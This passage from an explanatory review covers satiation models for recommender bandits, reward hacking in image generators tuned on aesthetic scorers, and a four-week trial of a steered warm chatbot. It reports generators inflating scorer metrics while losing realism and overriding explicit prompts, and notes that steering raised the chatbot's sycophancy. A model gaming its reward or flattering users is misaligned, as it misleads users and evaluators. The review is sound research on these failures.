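Among all participants, the differences were significant for the family comic and both sets of political cartoons, so Leqi and colleagues rejected the assumption that preferences are fixed. Their threshold was lenient, allowing a 10% chance of at least one false positive across the five series. At the more usual 5%, only the differences for the political cartoons would have been significant.

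The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the researchers resampled the ratings one at a time even though each person had rated ten strips from every series and some people rate everything generously. Totals over all 50 strips varied widely between people. The average total was 316.5 in rotation and 301.6 in blocks, with reported 95% intervals of 216 to 417 and 201 to 427, which overlap almost entirely.

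Splitting the readers left between 16 and 23 people in each group. The heavy readers who saw blocks rated all five series higher than those who saw the rotation, and the gap stayed fairly stable during the session. A group of 16 people who tend to give high ratings would produce the same pattern. Among light readers the gap widened as the session went on, which looks more like satiation. Nobody read the same strip twice, so if these readers were tiring of anything, it was the series rather than a particular strip.

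The experiment is therefore modest evidence on its own. But it is consistent with a large psychological literature on how enjoyment declines with repetition, and it tests the assumption in the setting where bandit algorithms use it.

### What a standard bandit algorithm assumes

In a standard bandit, each of K arms has a fixed average reward, and an algorithm picks one arm in each of T rounds. Here an arm would be a comic series and the reward a reader's rating. The algorithm has to try every arm often enough to find the best one without wasting many rounds on the others. One common method, UCB, adds a bonus to the average of each arm it has rarely tried, then picks the arm with the highest sum.

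Researchers judge such algorithms by their regret:

regret = T × average reward of the best arm − expected total reward

Every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least on the order of √(K × T), where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 224, or 0.02 per round, leaving out a constant factor. A good algorithm's regret per round shrinks toward zero as T grows, because it learns to play the best arm nearly all the time. Learning to do this is a mistake if people tire of whatever they get most.

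### Rewards that fall with every play

The simplest way to model boredom is to let an arm's reward depend on n, the number of times the algorithm has already played it:

reward of arm i = μᵢ(n), which never rises as n grows

Levine, Crammer and Mannor (2017) proposed this model in *Rotting Bandits*, with adverts and articles in mind. If the rewards are known, the best policy is the greedy one, which always plays the arm with the highest current reward. Each arm's rewards come in descending order, so in T plays the greedy policy collects the T largest rewards available.

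An algorithm that has to learn the rewards can go wrong by relying on old ones. In one of Levine and colleagues' simulations, the first arm's average reward was always 0.5, while the second's was 1 for its first 7,500 plays and 0.4 afterwards. After 30,000 plays of the second arm, its average over all of them would still be 0.55. An algorithm that chose arms by these averages would never switch to the first arm, and its total reward would be 16,500, compared with 18,750 for the best policy.

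Levine and colleagues therefore averaged only an arm's most recent plays, which gave a regret of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to √(K × T), apart from a logarithmic factor, which is nearly as low as with fixed preferences. Its algorithm compares the arms' rewards on their last play, then on their last two, and so on, and drops an arm once it trails by more than chance would explain.

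Rewards can also fall with age, as they do for news. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) found one method that handles either kind of decline without knowing which it faces. They also proved that no algorithm can handle both kinds in the same problem, since regret over T rounds is at least about T/8 in the worst case. Suppose a listener can choose between a favourite song and a news programme that will soon be out of date. If the song will wear out, it is better to hear the news first and save the song. If it won't, waiting wastes time, and nobody can tell whether it will without playing it.

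These models reduce the h in R(x, h) to a count that can only grow. That fits novelty decay but not satiation, which usually fades with rest.

### Arms that recover with rest

Immorlica, in *Recharging Bandits*, describes a model that came out of joint work with Robert Kleinberg in 2018. An arm's reward depends on τ, the number of rounds since its last play:

reward of arm i = fᵢ(τ)

The function rises with τ and is concave, so each further round of rest adds no more than the one before. In Cella and Cesa-Bianchi's (2019) example of a music recommender, a standard algorithm would settle on playing only a listener's favourite genre, and the listener would grow tired of it.

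For example, suppose that arm A pays 4, 7 or 9 if its last play was 1, 2 or 3 rounds ago, and 10 if it was at least 4 rounds ago. Arm B always pays 6. A fresh comparison, the kind that preference training usually collects, favours A by 10 to 6. These are the long-run results of different schedules:

| Schedule | Rewards in one cycle | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 4 |
| Always B | 6 | 6 |
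| A every second round | 7, 6 | 6.5 |
| A every third round | 9, 6, 6 | 7 |
| A every fourth round | 10, 6, 6, 6 | 7 |
| A every fifth round | 10, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.8 |

Arm A wins when both arms are fresh, but playing it every round gives the worst result, and rationing it gives the best. A greedy policy alternates between the two arms because it switches to B when A's reward is only 4 and returns to A as soon as the reward recovers to 7, one round too early.

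A standard algorithm's result would depend on how it explored. If it alternated between the arms during a trial period, it would get rewards of 7 from A and 6 from B. If it then committed to A, it would get 4 a round from then on. If it instead tried A for many rounds in a row, it would get mostly 4s, commit to B and get 6 a round. Standard regret would not show any problem with this second outcome, because B is the best single arm.

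The best schedule is easy to find by hand with only two arms, but with more, the arms' schedules collide. For example, an arm due every second round and another due every third are both due every sixth. According to *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022), Immorlica and Kleinberg started from the most that each arm can earn from a given share of the rounds. In the example, A gets a third of the rounds and earns 9/3 = 3 per round, averaged over all rounds, while B gets the other two thirds and earns 4. Turning these shares into an actual sequence is harder, and *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) describes this step as a form of randomized rounding.

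With more computing time, the result can get arbitrarily close to the best possible average. A repeating schedule of 50 rounds is long enough to get within 10% with five arms. Even the greedy policy earns at least half of the best total, and in the example it earns 93%. Without concavity, a later algorithm in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* still guarantees about 63%.

### A hidden level of satiation

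The recharging model ignores everything before an arm's last play. Someone who heard a song ten times in a row yesterday should be as ready for it today as someone who heard it once. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, instead gave each arm a level of satiation s that builds up and drains away:

next s = γ × (s + 1 if the arm was played, or s + 0 if not) + noise

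reward = b − λ × s

In this model, b is the reward of a fresh arm, γ is the share of satiation that remains after each round, and λ sets how much satiation lowers the reward. One arm in the simulations had b = 10, γ = 0.8 and λ = 2. Without noise, playing it repeatedly gives rewards of 10, 8.4, 7.1, 6.1 and so on, falling toward 2. If the algorithm then stops playing the arm, its reward is back above 9 after ten rounds. The model resembles the formula for hedonic adaptation, except that the reference level there followed how good the experience was, while satiation here depends only on how often the experience occurs.

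When all the arms are identical and there is no noise, the greedy policy is optimal, and it plays them in rotation. Variety is therefore the best choice even for someone who doesn't value it for its own sake. When the arms differ, letting the best one recover can increase the total reward, so the algorithm has to plan ahead. Planning 30 rounds with five arms took a commercial solver 1,610 seconds. Planning in windows of up to 15 rounds took less than two seconds and produced nearly as much reward.

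In practice nobody knows γ and λ in advance. Leqi and colleagues estimate them by playing each arm many times in a row and recording how far each reward falls short of the first. The shortfalls lie near a line:

next shortfall = γ × present shortfall + λ × γ

For the arm above, the shortfalls are 0, 1.6, 2.88 and so on, so the slope is 0.8, the intercept is 1.6, and λ is 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. The algorithm then plans with these estimates. Its regret is of order K^(1/2) × T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor.

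That guarantee compares the algorithm with the best plan for each window, starting from the satiation the algorithm has already caused, so it does not count the harm of having worn a listener out before the window began. The exploration could also be unbearable, because with five arms and 10,000 rounds it would play each arm about 93 times in a row. The method also treats an arm's first reward as an exact measurement of b, but a single rating from a person is hardly exact.

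Leqi and colleagues suggested that later algorithms might keep refining their estimates while they plan, by acting on optimistic guesses about uncertain arms. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (2026) applies optimism to such hidden states. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025), an action's reward also depends on a changing state, along with a fixed parameter, and the algorithm scores the action by the highest reward consistent with the data.

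### Runs and rhythms

People sometimes want a few songs by the same artist in a row, or a certain kind of music only at weekends. Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues (2022), in *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits*, allow for both by recording when the algorithm last switched to or away from an arm:

reward of arm i = μᵢ(τ)

A positive τ is the number of rounds since the arm's last play, and a negative τ means that the algorithm has just played it that many times in a row. The reward can't rise from the second play of a run onward, but during a rest it can follow any pattern between 0 and 1. For example, a song's reward could peak seven rounds after its last play.

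This freedom means that a greedy policy can do badly. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 after a rest but only 0.01 when played twice in a row, and another always gives 0. A greedy policy keeps playing the first arm and averages 0.01 a round in the long run. Alternating between the two averages 0.5, because the first arm recovers while the second is played. Concavity prevents this failure in the recharging model.

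Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. With K arms, a repeating cycle of d rounds can come within about (K + 2) / d of the best reward per round, a loss of at most 0.14 with five arms and a 50-round cycle. For an algorithm that must learn the rewards, Laforgue and colleagues prove a regret of order K × T^(3/4) over T rounds, again ignoring logarithms, when rewards stay constant during a run. With five arms and 10,000 rounds, that is 5,000 out of a possible 10,000. Someone who hears 30 songs a day needs almost a year to reach 10,000, so the guarantee is nearly useless for a single listener. A service would have to pool data from many listeners, but the light and heavy comic readers may have differed even in whether they preferred variety.

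### Liking that grows, spreads or follows the recommender

None of the four models lets liking for an arm keep growing with repeated plays. But in Madison and Schiölde's experiment, people's liking for music rose over 28 hearings. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) and *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) study arms whose rewards grow with use.

Rising rewards are harder to learn about than falling ones. When rewards only fall, an arm's past average is an upper limit on its next reward, apart from noise, so an algorithm can safely ignore an arm that has fallen behind. It can't safely do so if the arm might improve. Suppose a difficult piece of music gives a reward of 3 at first and 0.1 more with each play, up to a maximum of 9, while an easy piece always gives 6. The difficult piece matches the easy one on its 31st play, but its total reward takes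 61 plays to catch up, and anyone who stops before then will conclude that the easy piece was the better choice.

The models also treat arms as independent. Leqi and colleagues mention a diner who is sick of one pizzeria and so avoids another. If each pizzeria is a separate arm, the algorithm will send the diner to the second one and wrongly attribute the low rating to the restaurant. In *Influential Bandits* (2025), playing one arm can change the rewards of others, so watching a film can reduce interest in similar films or increase interest in related ones. This requires estimating K × (K − 1) influences for K arms, while the rebounding model has two satiation parameters per arm. Grouping similar items into one arm, as the comics experiment did, is simpler, but someone must decide in advance what counts as similar.

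*Ads that Stick* (2025) schedules adverts by accounting for mere exposure, hedonic adaptation and annoyance at repetition together. It cites estimates between 0.7 and 0.99 for a parameter describing how well people retain what they have seen, and reports that the choice of schedule matters most within that range. If the parameter is the share that remains after each step, the effect of an advert halves after 2 steps at 0.7 and after 69 at 0.99. A schedule based on the wrong estimate could therefore be far off. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) considers the error of pushing novelty after users have had enough of it, the opposite of endless repetition.

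In the four models a recommender can tire people out, but they recover or lose interest in predictable ways, and their underlying tastes stay put. Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, let tastes follow past choices. The recommender shows a menu of items, and the person picks one at random with these probabilities:

P(item i) = score of i / sum of the scores on the menu

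Each score depends on the person's memory of earlier choices, with recent ones counting more. Suppose a genre's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of that memory. Someone who has only ever chosen pop would pick jazz over pop about 9% of the time. If the recommender leaves pop off the menu until the person's memory is half jazz and half pop, that rises to 50%.

Agarwal and Brown proved that when liking grows roughly in proportion to familiarity, and memory is long but not unlimited, an algorithm can do about as well as nearly any fixed mix of items. But the reward in their model goes to the recommender and can be advertising revenue, so an algorithm can have low regret while moving people toward tastes that are bad for them. Rewarding enjoyment instead of revenue would not fully solve this, as Carroll and colleagues showed with the user who comes to value conspiracy theories.

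Even if their tastes are stable, people may not want a recommender to maximize the sum of their momentary ratings. In the comics experiment, 40 people read series chosen by UCB and 74 picked their own. The UCB group gave slightly higher total ratings, 323.7 against 319.4. Afterwards, 81% of those who had picked for themselves said the sequence had captured their preferences well, compared with 75% of the UCB group. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. The figure was lowest, at 63%, among people who had read the comics in blocks.

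## Image generators trained on aesthetic scores

An image generator makes a new picture for each request, whereas a recommender can only choose among comics that artists have already drawn. Developers can therefore train the generator to make whatever people approve of. They do this with scorers, which are reward models for pictures.

### How a scorer trains a generator

Many scorers build on CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into long lists of numbers called vectors. CLIP gives a picture and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. To make the scorers HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore, researchers adjusted CLIP using people's choices between generated pictures. HPS calculates its score from the angle between the two vectors:

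score = (picture vector · text vector) / (length of picture vector × length of text vector)

This score depends on how well the picture fits the request and how attractive people tend to find such pictures, with no fixed rule for when the two conflict. The older Aesthetic Score, also called LAION Aesthetics, uses a small network added to CLIP to rate the picture without considering the request.

In a common training method called GRPO, the generator makes several pictures for the same request, and the scorer rates them all. Each picture then gets an advantage:

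advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.35. The average is 0.32 and the standard deviation is about 0.019, so the last picture has an advantage of about 1.6, although its score is only 0.03 above the average. If the scorer's errors are about that large, training reinforces them as strongly as real improvements.

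### High scores for flawed pictures

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Janus-Pro, a model that can generate images, on different scorers. One copy learned from HPS, another from an object detector that checked whether the requested objects were present, and a third from a language model that judged whether the picture matched the request. Full training took about 3,000 steps.

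In the HPS run, HPS and the Aesthetic Score rose while measures of whether the pictures contained the right objects in the right places fell. The colours became so saturated that the pictures looked unrealistic. As with peak shift, the scorer may have given higher scores to colours more extreme than any its judges had approved. The run's metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, even though researchers built it from the same kind of human choices as HPS. This suggests that much of the gain on HPS was specific to that scorer. Similarly, Anthropic's language model kept improving on one reward model but not on a closely matched one.

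Every run also produced impossible objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether such artifacts lower a picture's score, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in each pair were made for the same request, but only one had artifacts. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), and the Aesthetic Score did so in 84 (42%). Random guessing would usually fall within seven percentage points of 50%, so HPS did no better than chance and the Aesthetic Score did somewhat worse. ImageReward, a scorer built on a different model, scored the clean picture higher in 68% of pairs.

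The two pictures in a pair could also differ in colour and composition, and the labels recorded which one had artifacts, not which one people liked more. Some viewers might prefer a striking picture of a six-fingered hand to a dull picture of a normal one. The test therefore shows that these scorers are poor at detecting artifacts, but not how often they mispredict what people like overall.

Hong and colleagues responded by adding a scorer for artifacts alone. It asks a vision-language model (a language model that can also process pictures) whether a picture contains any, and compares the probabilities of the two answers:

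artifact reward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A program repeatedly rewrote the question and kept the versions that best separated about 200 labelled examples. The final wording includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. This scorer rated the clean picture higher 80% of the time, though the researchers had tuned it for this specific task.

They then trained Janus-Pro on HPS and the artifact reward together. The table shows how the language model GPT-4o rated the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

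| Model | Match with request | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Janus-Pro, before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Trained on HPS and artifact reward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Large Janus-Pro, before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Trained on HPS and artifact reward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPS training improved the small model on all three measures, so it was not simply reward hacking (raising the score without improving what it was meant to track). In the large model, which started out better, beauty rose but realism fell. The artifact reward more than made up for the lost realism but reduced beauty in both models, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. A different model rated the pictures, so the ratings don't establish which version people would prefer.

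### Preference mode collapse

Even a scorer that judged every picture correctly could make a generator monotonous, because it scores one picture at a time. Suppose that 10% of a generator's pictures are glossy and that these score one point higher than the rest. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimum multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(score / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If λ is 1, the share of glossy pictures rises to 23%. If λ is 0.2, it rises to 94%, and with no penalty every picture is glossy. A bandit algorithm that commits to the arm with the best average has the same problem when people tire of what they get most.

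Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this narrowing "preference mode collapse" and built a test for it, DivGenBench. It has 3,200 prompts (written requests), 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- For faces, prompts ask for people of different ages, ethnicities and features. The measure is the average similarity between all pairs of generated faces, so lower is better.
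- For styles, prompts name 27 kinds of painting. The measure estimates how much of a large collection of real paintings the generated pictures come close to, relative to a second set of real paintings.
- For layout, prompts ask for several objects, such as three boats. The measure is 1 minus the average overlap between the objects' positions in different pictures for the same prompt.
- For tone, prompts ask for particular lighting or colours. The measure adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

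The researchers tested FLUX, a widely used generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, before and after training on HPS. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are versions of the method described above, SRPO is a different method, and the researchers developed D²-Align themselves.

| Model | HPS score | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
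| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest HPS score but lost three quarters of FLUX's range of styles. Most of the prompts explicitly asked for different things, so the model also failed to follow instructions. When Chen and colleagues trained on CLIP's original score alongside HPS, Flow-GRPO's style measure rose to 0.133, still below FLUX's. Hong and colleagues also found that combining scorers only partly solved the problem.

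The difference also showed in human judgments. Twenty evaluators compared sets of pictures from all five models and picked the set that best delivered the requested variety. For tone, they chose FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Random choices would give each model 20%.

D²-Align tries to correct the scorer's bias before training the generator. Chen and colleagues had noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt reduced the score of a glossy picture. Instead of searching for such words, they learn a vector b that shifts the vector of any prompt:

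corrected text vector = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

Here e₊ and e₋ are the prompt's vector plus b and minus b, each rescaled to length 1. The researchers first freeze the generator and adjust b over 3,000 steps to make the generator's existing pictures score as high as possible. They then fix b and train the generator on the corrected score. This may work because adding gloss raises the score less once the generator's ordinary pictures already score well.

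The method produced more varied images than FLUX and still raised the HPS score. But Chen and colleagues trained the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. SRPO also ran for 20 steps, and it kept most of FLUX's variety or increased it. Steps are not equivalent across methods, but a fairer comparison would stop each method at the same HPS score.

### Scoring *The Scream*

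If scorers favour a narrow range of pictures, they should give low scores to much of the art that people value. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, a paper arguing against a universal aesthetic standard for image models. They used HPSv3, a newer scorer in the HPS family. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished generated pictures typically score 10 to 15. Ordinary pictures from Google's generator Nano Banana averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 2.98, so Munch's painting was 2.3 standard deviations below that average. A flower study by Renoir scored 8.44. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73, according to a poster for the same paper.

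About 10,000 real artworks in many styles scored significantly lower than generated pictures, and some scorers ranked the artworks below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini.

One possible reason is that these scorers were trained mainly on generated pictures and photographs, with few paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that the harm is the same whatever the cause, since a generator trained on such scores will learn to avoid those styles. That is true, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adding paintings to the training data could fix a scorer that misjudges them. It would not help if most people, given a few seconds, would choose a polished landscape over a screaming figure, as HPSv3's scores imply. In that case the low score would accurately predict people's reaction on first exposure, and the mistake would be to treat that reaction as a measure of artistic worth. Showing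 *The Scream* and generated pictures to the same judges would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Requests for unpolished pictures

Guo and colleagues also tested whether aesthetic training stops a generator from making unpolished pictures on request. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that rating guidelines treat as bad, such as blur, darkness or a gloomy mood. One rewritten prompt describes a dim, lonely street where a faded red bus is barely visible. Each generator made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt.

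If a generator followed the rewritten prompt, its second picture should have a much lower HPSv3 score than its first. (The researchers used the original caption when scoring both.)

| Generator | Average score of second picture | Drop from first picture |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| FLUX trained with DanceGRPO | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
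| Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 2.7 | 9.4 |

FLUX trained with DanceGRPO kept producing polished pictures. In about 64% of cases, its second picture matched the rewritten prompt no better than its first, according to a language model whose judgments agreed well with people's.

The effect was less clear for other generators. Training on PickScore made Stable Diffusion's unpolished pictures score higher, but it did not significantly change how often the second picture fitted the rewritten prompt better than the first. Playground, a generator tuned for beauty, had about the same drop as SDXL, Guo and colleagues' comparison model. Aesthetic training can therefore make a generator override explicit requests, but how much depends on the scorer and the training.

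The scorers varied just as widely. When Guo and colleagues gave them the rewritten prompt and both pictures, HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score only 38% of the time, compared with 85% for PickScore and 91% for the original CLIP. So the prompts were not too complicated for CLIP, and the preference training that turns it into a scorer can weaken its ability to match pictures to requests. HPSv3 was also biased against negative emotions. The researchers edited the same face to show different emotions, and when the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time.

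Guo and colleagues answer several objections. One is that developers need this kind of training for safety. They reply that horror, decay and grief are not dangerous in themselves, and that hiding them protects the developer's reputation more than the user. Another objection is that the rewritten prompts ask for technical flaws. They accept that blur might be a flaw, but point out that artists use it to suggest movement, and that darkness or sadness is clearly a choice.

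A stronger objection is that most users want attractive pictures, so a polished default is practical. The paper partly accepts this, since it allows a generator to follow general taste when the user hasn't asked for anything else. Its main argument is about explicit requests. Nano Banana makes attractive pictures by default and unattractive ones when asked, which is good evidence that a generator can have a polished default and still follow such requests.

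### Krea and the AI look

Many users recognize generated pictures by an "AI look" of bright colours, waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. In July 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea, a generator designed to avoid it. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's explanation for this look. Developers often use LAION Aesthetics to select a generator's first training pictures, and Krea found that this scorer strongly favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. The same bias can therefore enter twice, through the choice of training pictures and through the score used for tuning.

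Krea also blamed the practice of pooling everyone's preferences. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both may satisfy neither. Suppose the first user scores a fashion photograph 3, a glossy compromise 2 and a minimalist drawing −1, and the second user's scores for the photograph and the drawing are swapped. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first user picks the photograph over the compromise 73% of the time, and the second does so 5% of the time. In the pooled data, users choose the compromise over the photograph in 61% of comparisons and, by symmetry, over the drawing equally often. A reward model would rank the compromise first, although it is neither user's favourite.

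Krea therefore trained FLUX.1 Krea toward its own team's taste. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), notes on Krea's account, reports that fewer than a million carefully chosen pictures were enough for large gains. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, people liked the results about as much as those of the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. Of the FLUX models that Guo and colleagues tested, FLUX.1 Krea also followed the rewritten prompts best. That supports Krea's approach, though Krea started from a rawer version of FLUX than the others, so its training was not the only difference. In Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*, however, a blogger tested the hosted version and found that it avoided the look only in certain cases.

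Krea (2026) introduced its next generator, Krea 2, in May as a model for nearly any style instead of one particular taste, and hoped that its technology would lead to tools that feel "unopinionated". Lee, Millon and colleagues describe its training in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, published in June. They left AI-generated pictures out of the initial training data because even a small proportion biased the model's output. They used quality scores to remove only extremely poor pictures, since a scorer might otherwise discard deliberately blurred ones.

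Later they collected preferences from in-house judges who knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. Such judges may recognize a mannerism that would appeal to a newcomer, but they may also care about things ordinary users never notice.

In the final stage, Lee and colleagues used four rewards: beauty, prompt-following, text rendering and avoiding artifacts. They added the artifact reward because training on beauty and prompt-following alone could produce pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. They trained the beauty scorer on preference data from the previous stage.

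### A reward for variety

Krea 2 also has a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the generator. The expander could learn to add the same safe, high-scoring style to every request. To counter this, Lee and colleagues generated a group of pictures for each request and rewarded visual differences within the group. They tried reducing this reward during training, but the pictures quickly lost their variety once it became too small, so they had to keep it on throughout.

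A simple model can explain why the loss was so quick. Let p be the share of pictures in the house style, which scores d points higher than the one alternative. Two randomly chosen pictures differ in style with probability 2p(1 − p). If w is the weight of the variety reward, the expander maximizes:

total reward = d × p + w × 2p(1 − p)

The best share for the house style is p = 1/2 + d / (4w), up to a maximum of 1. If d is 0.2, the house style gets 55% of the pictures when w is 1, 75% when w is 0.2, and all of them when w is 0.1. The variety reward doesn't change which style scores higher, so lowering w brings back the pressure toward a single style.

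This reward scores a set of pictures, which HPS and PickScore cannot do, but the set contains only the pictures made for one request. A user who sees the same mixture of ten styles every day for a year could still tire of it, and the training would not detect that.

### Does the look wear off?

The artifacts in Janus-Pro's pictures and the similarity of FLUX's faces are mainly failures of the scorer, because people can see them immediately. The most heavily trained models were not popular at first sight either. When Chen and colleagues' evaluators chose the best of five pictures for each of 100 prompts, D²-Align won 48.2% of the votes. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO each received fewer, despite their higher HPS scores.

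Milder gloss may be different, because HPS was trained on human choices. The high scores it gives vivid colour probably exaggerate a real human taste. But the evidence that people prefer the AI look at first sight is weak. The developers of FLUX.1 Krea report that it avoided that look and still matched FLUX1.1 [pro] in preference tests. Krea 2 ranked among the ten best models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which is based on people's votes between pairs of pictures.

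It is even less certain that people tire of the look, because none of these studies followed the same viewers over time. Chen and colleagues' evaluators made one-off choices, and Krea has not published a comparison between its experienced judges and newcomers. Complaints about the look often come from professionals and enthusiasts, who have seen thousands of generated pictures. They may have grown tired of it or disliked it from the start.

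Guo and colleagues suggest on their poster that exposure could have the opposite effect. Users who keep getting glossy pictures may learn to regard them as good, and the next scorer would then be trained on those preferences. They present no measurements of this, but it would fit the mere-exposure effect. In contrast, people liked the weekly meat sauce less over ten weeks.

An experiment could test both possibilities by showing one group new pictures from a glossy, narrow generator every day for a month and another group pictures from a more varied one. No picture would appear twice, so any change would come from exposure to the style. Both groups would then rate the same mixed set of pictures, as would a third group that had seen neither generator's work. If the first group rated glossy pictures lower than the third group did, viewers would have tired of the look. If the first group rated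 them higher, viewers would have come to like the look, and new ratings from experienced users would reinforce it instead of correcting it.

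## Four weeks with a chatbot built to be warm

In one trial, about 2,000 British adults talked every weekday for four weeks to a version of the same model that was warm, cold or somewhere in between. Participants found the warm versions much more engaging at first, but most of that advantage was gone by the end of the month. Nobody has yet run a month-long study of people looking at generated pictures.

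### Setting a model's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify, and varied how "relationship-seeking" it was. A highly relationship-seeking version jokes, claims to have feelings and life experiences, and gradually confides in the user. The least relationship-seeking version gives formal, impersonal answers.

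To control this, they used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues changed the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is its strength. The researchers found v using about 16,000 pairs of answers, each with one warm answer and one cold one. They left the model unchanged and adjusted v until adding it made the warm answers more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The five versions in the trial had λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 is the ordinary model.

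Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can undo them by asking for a different tone. In simulations, such requests moved models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, and strongly steered models by less than 0.25 points. A separate group of 297 people found versions with a higher λ warmer and hardly less coherent. But steering also raised sycophancy scores, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so people in the trial may have been responding partly to a model that agreed with them more.

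Each participant kept one version for the month and talked to it for five to ten minutes a day. Kirk and colleagues also chose at random whether people discussed their personal lives or British politics, and whether the model had summaries of earlier conversations. People rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation and answered questions about their attachment to it every Friday. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final session.

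In a parallel study, 1,506 other people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the chatbot within each study, but not to the studies themselves, so any difference between the studies could partly reflect who took part.

### Ratings over twenty sessions

The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). The figures are averages over the month, except the last, which is from the end of the trial.

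| What people rated, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for helpfulness.

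In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or 3.2 points in total, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 in total. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from the rise in ratings of the cold versions, so habituation to warmth can explain at most half of it.

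The earlier formula for partial adaptation would produce the same pattern. If people judge a model against the conversations they have become used to, ratings of a warm model will fall and ratings of a cold one will rise. If the gap had settled at 4 of its original 11 points, k, the share of the reference level that people subtract, would be about 0.64. But the researchers fitted straight lines, which cannot show whether the gap had settled. If extended, those lines would meet after about 11 more sessions. Each person saw only one version, so people may also have started to use the rating scale differently without enjoying the conversations any more or less.

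Kirk and colleagues note that helpfulness ratings stayed stable and conclude that people habituated to the model's appeal but not to its usefulness. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout, so there was no gap that could have narrowed.

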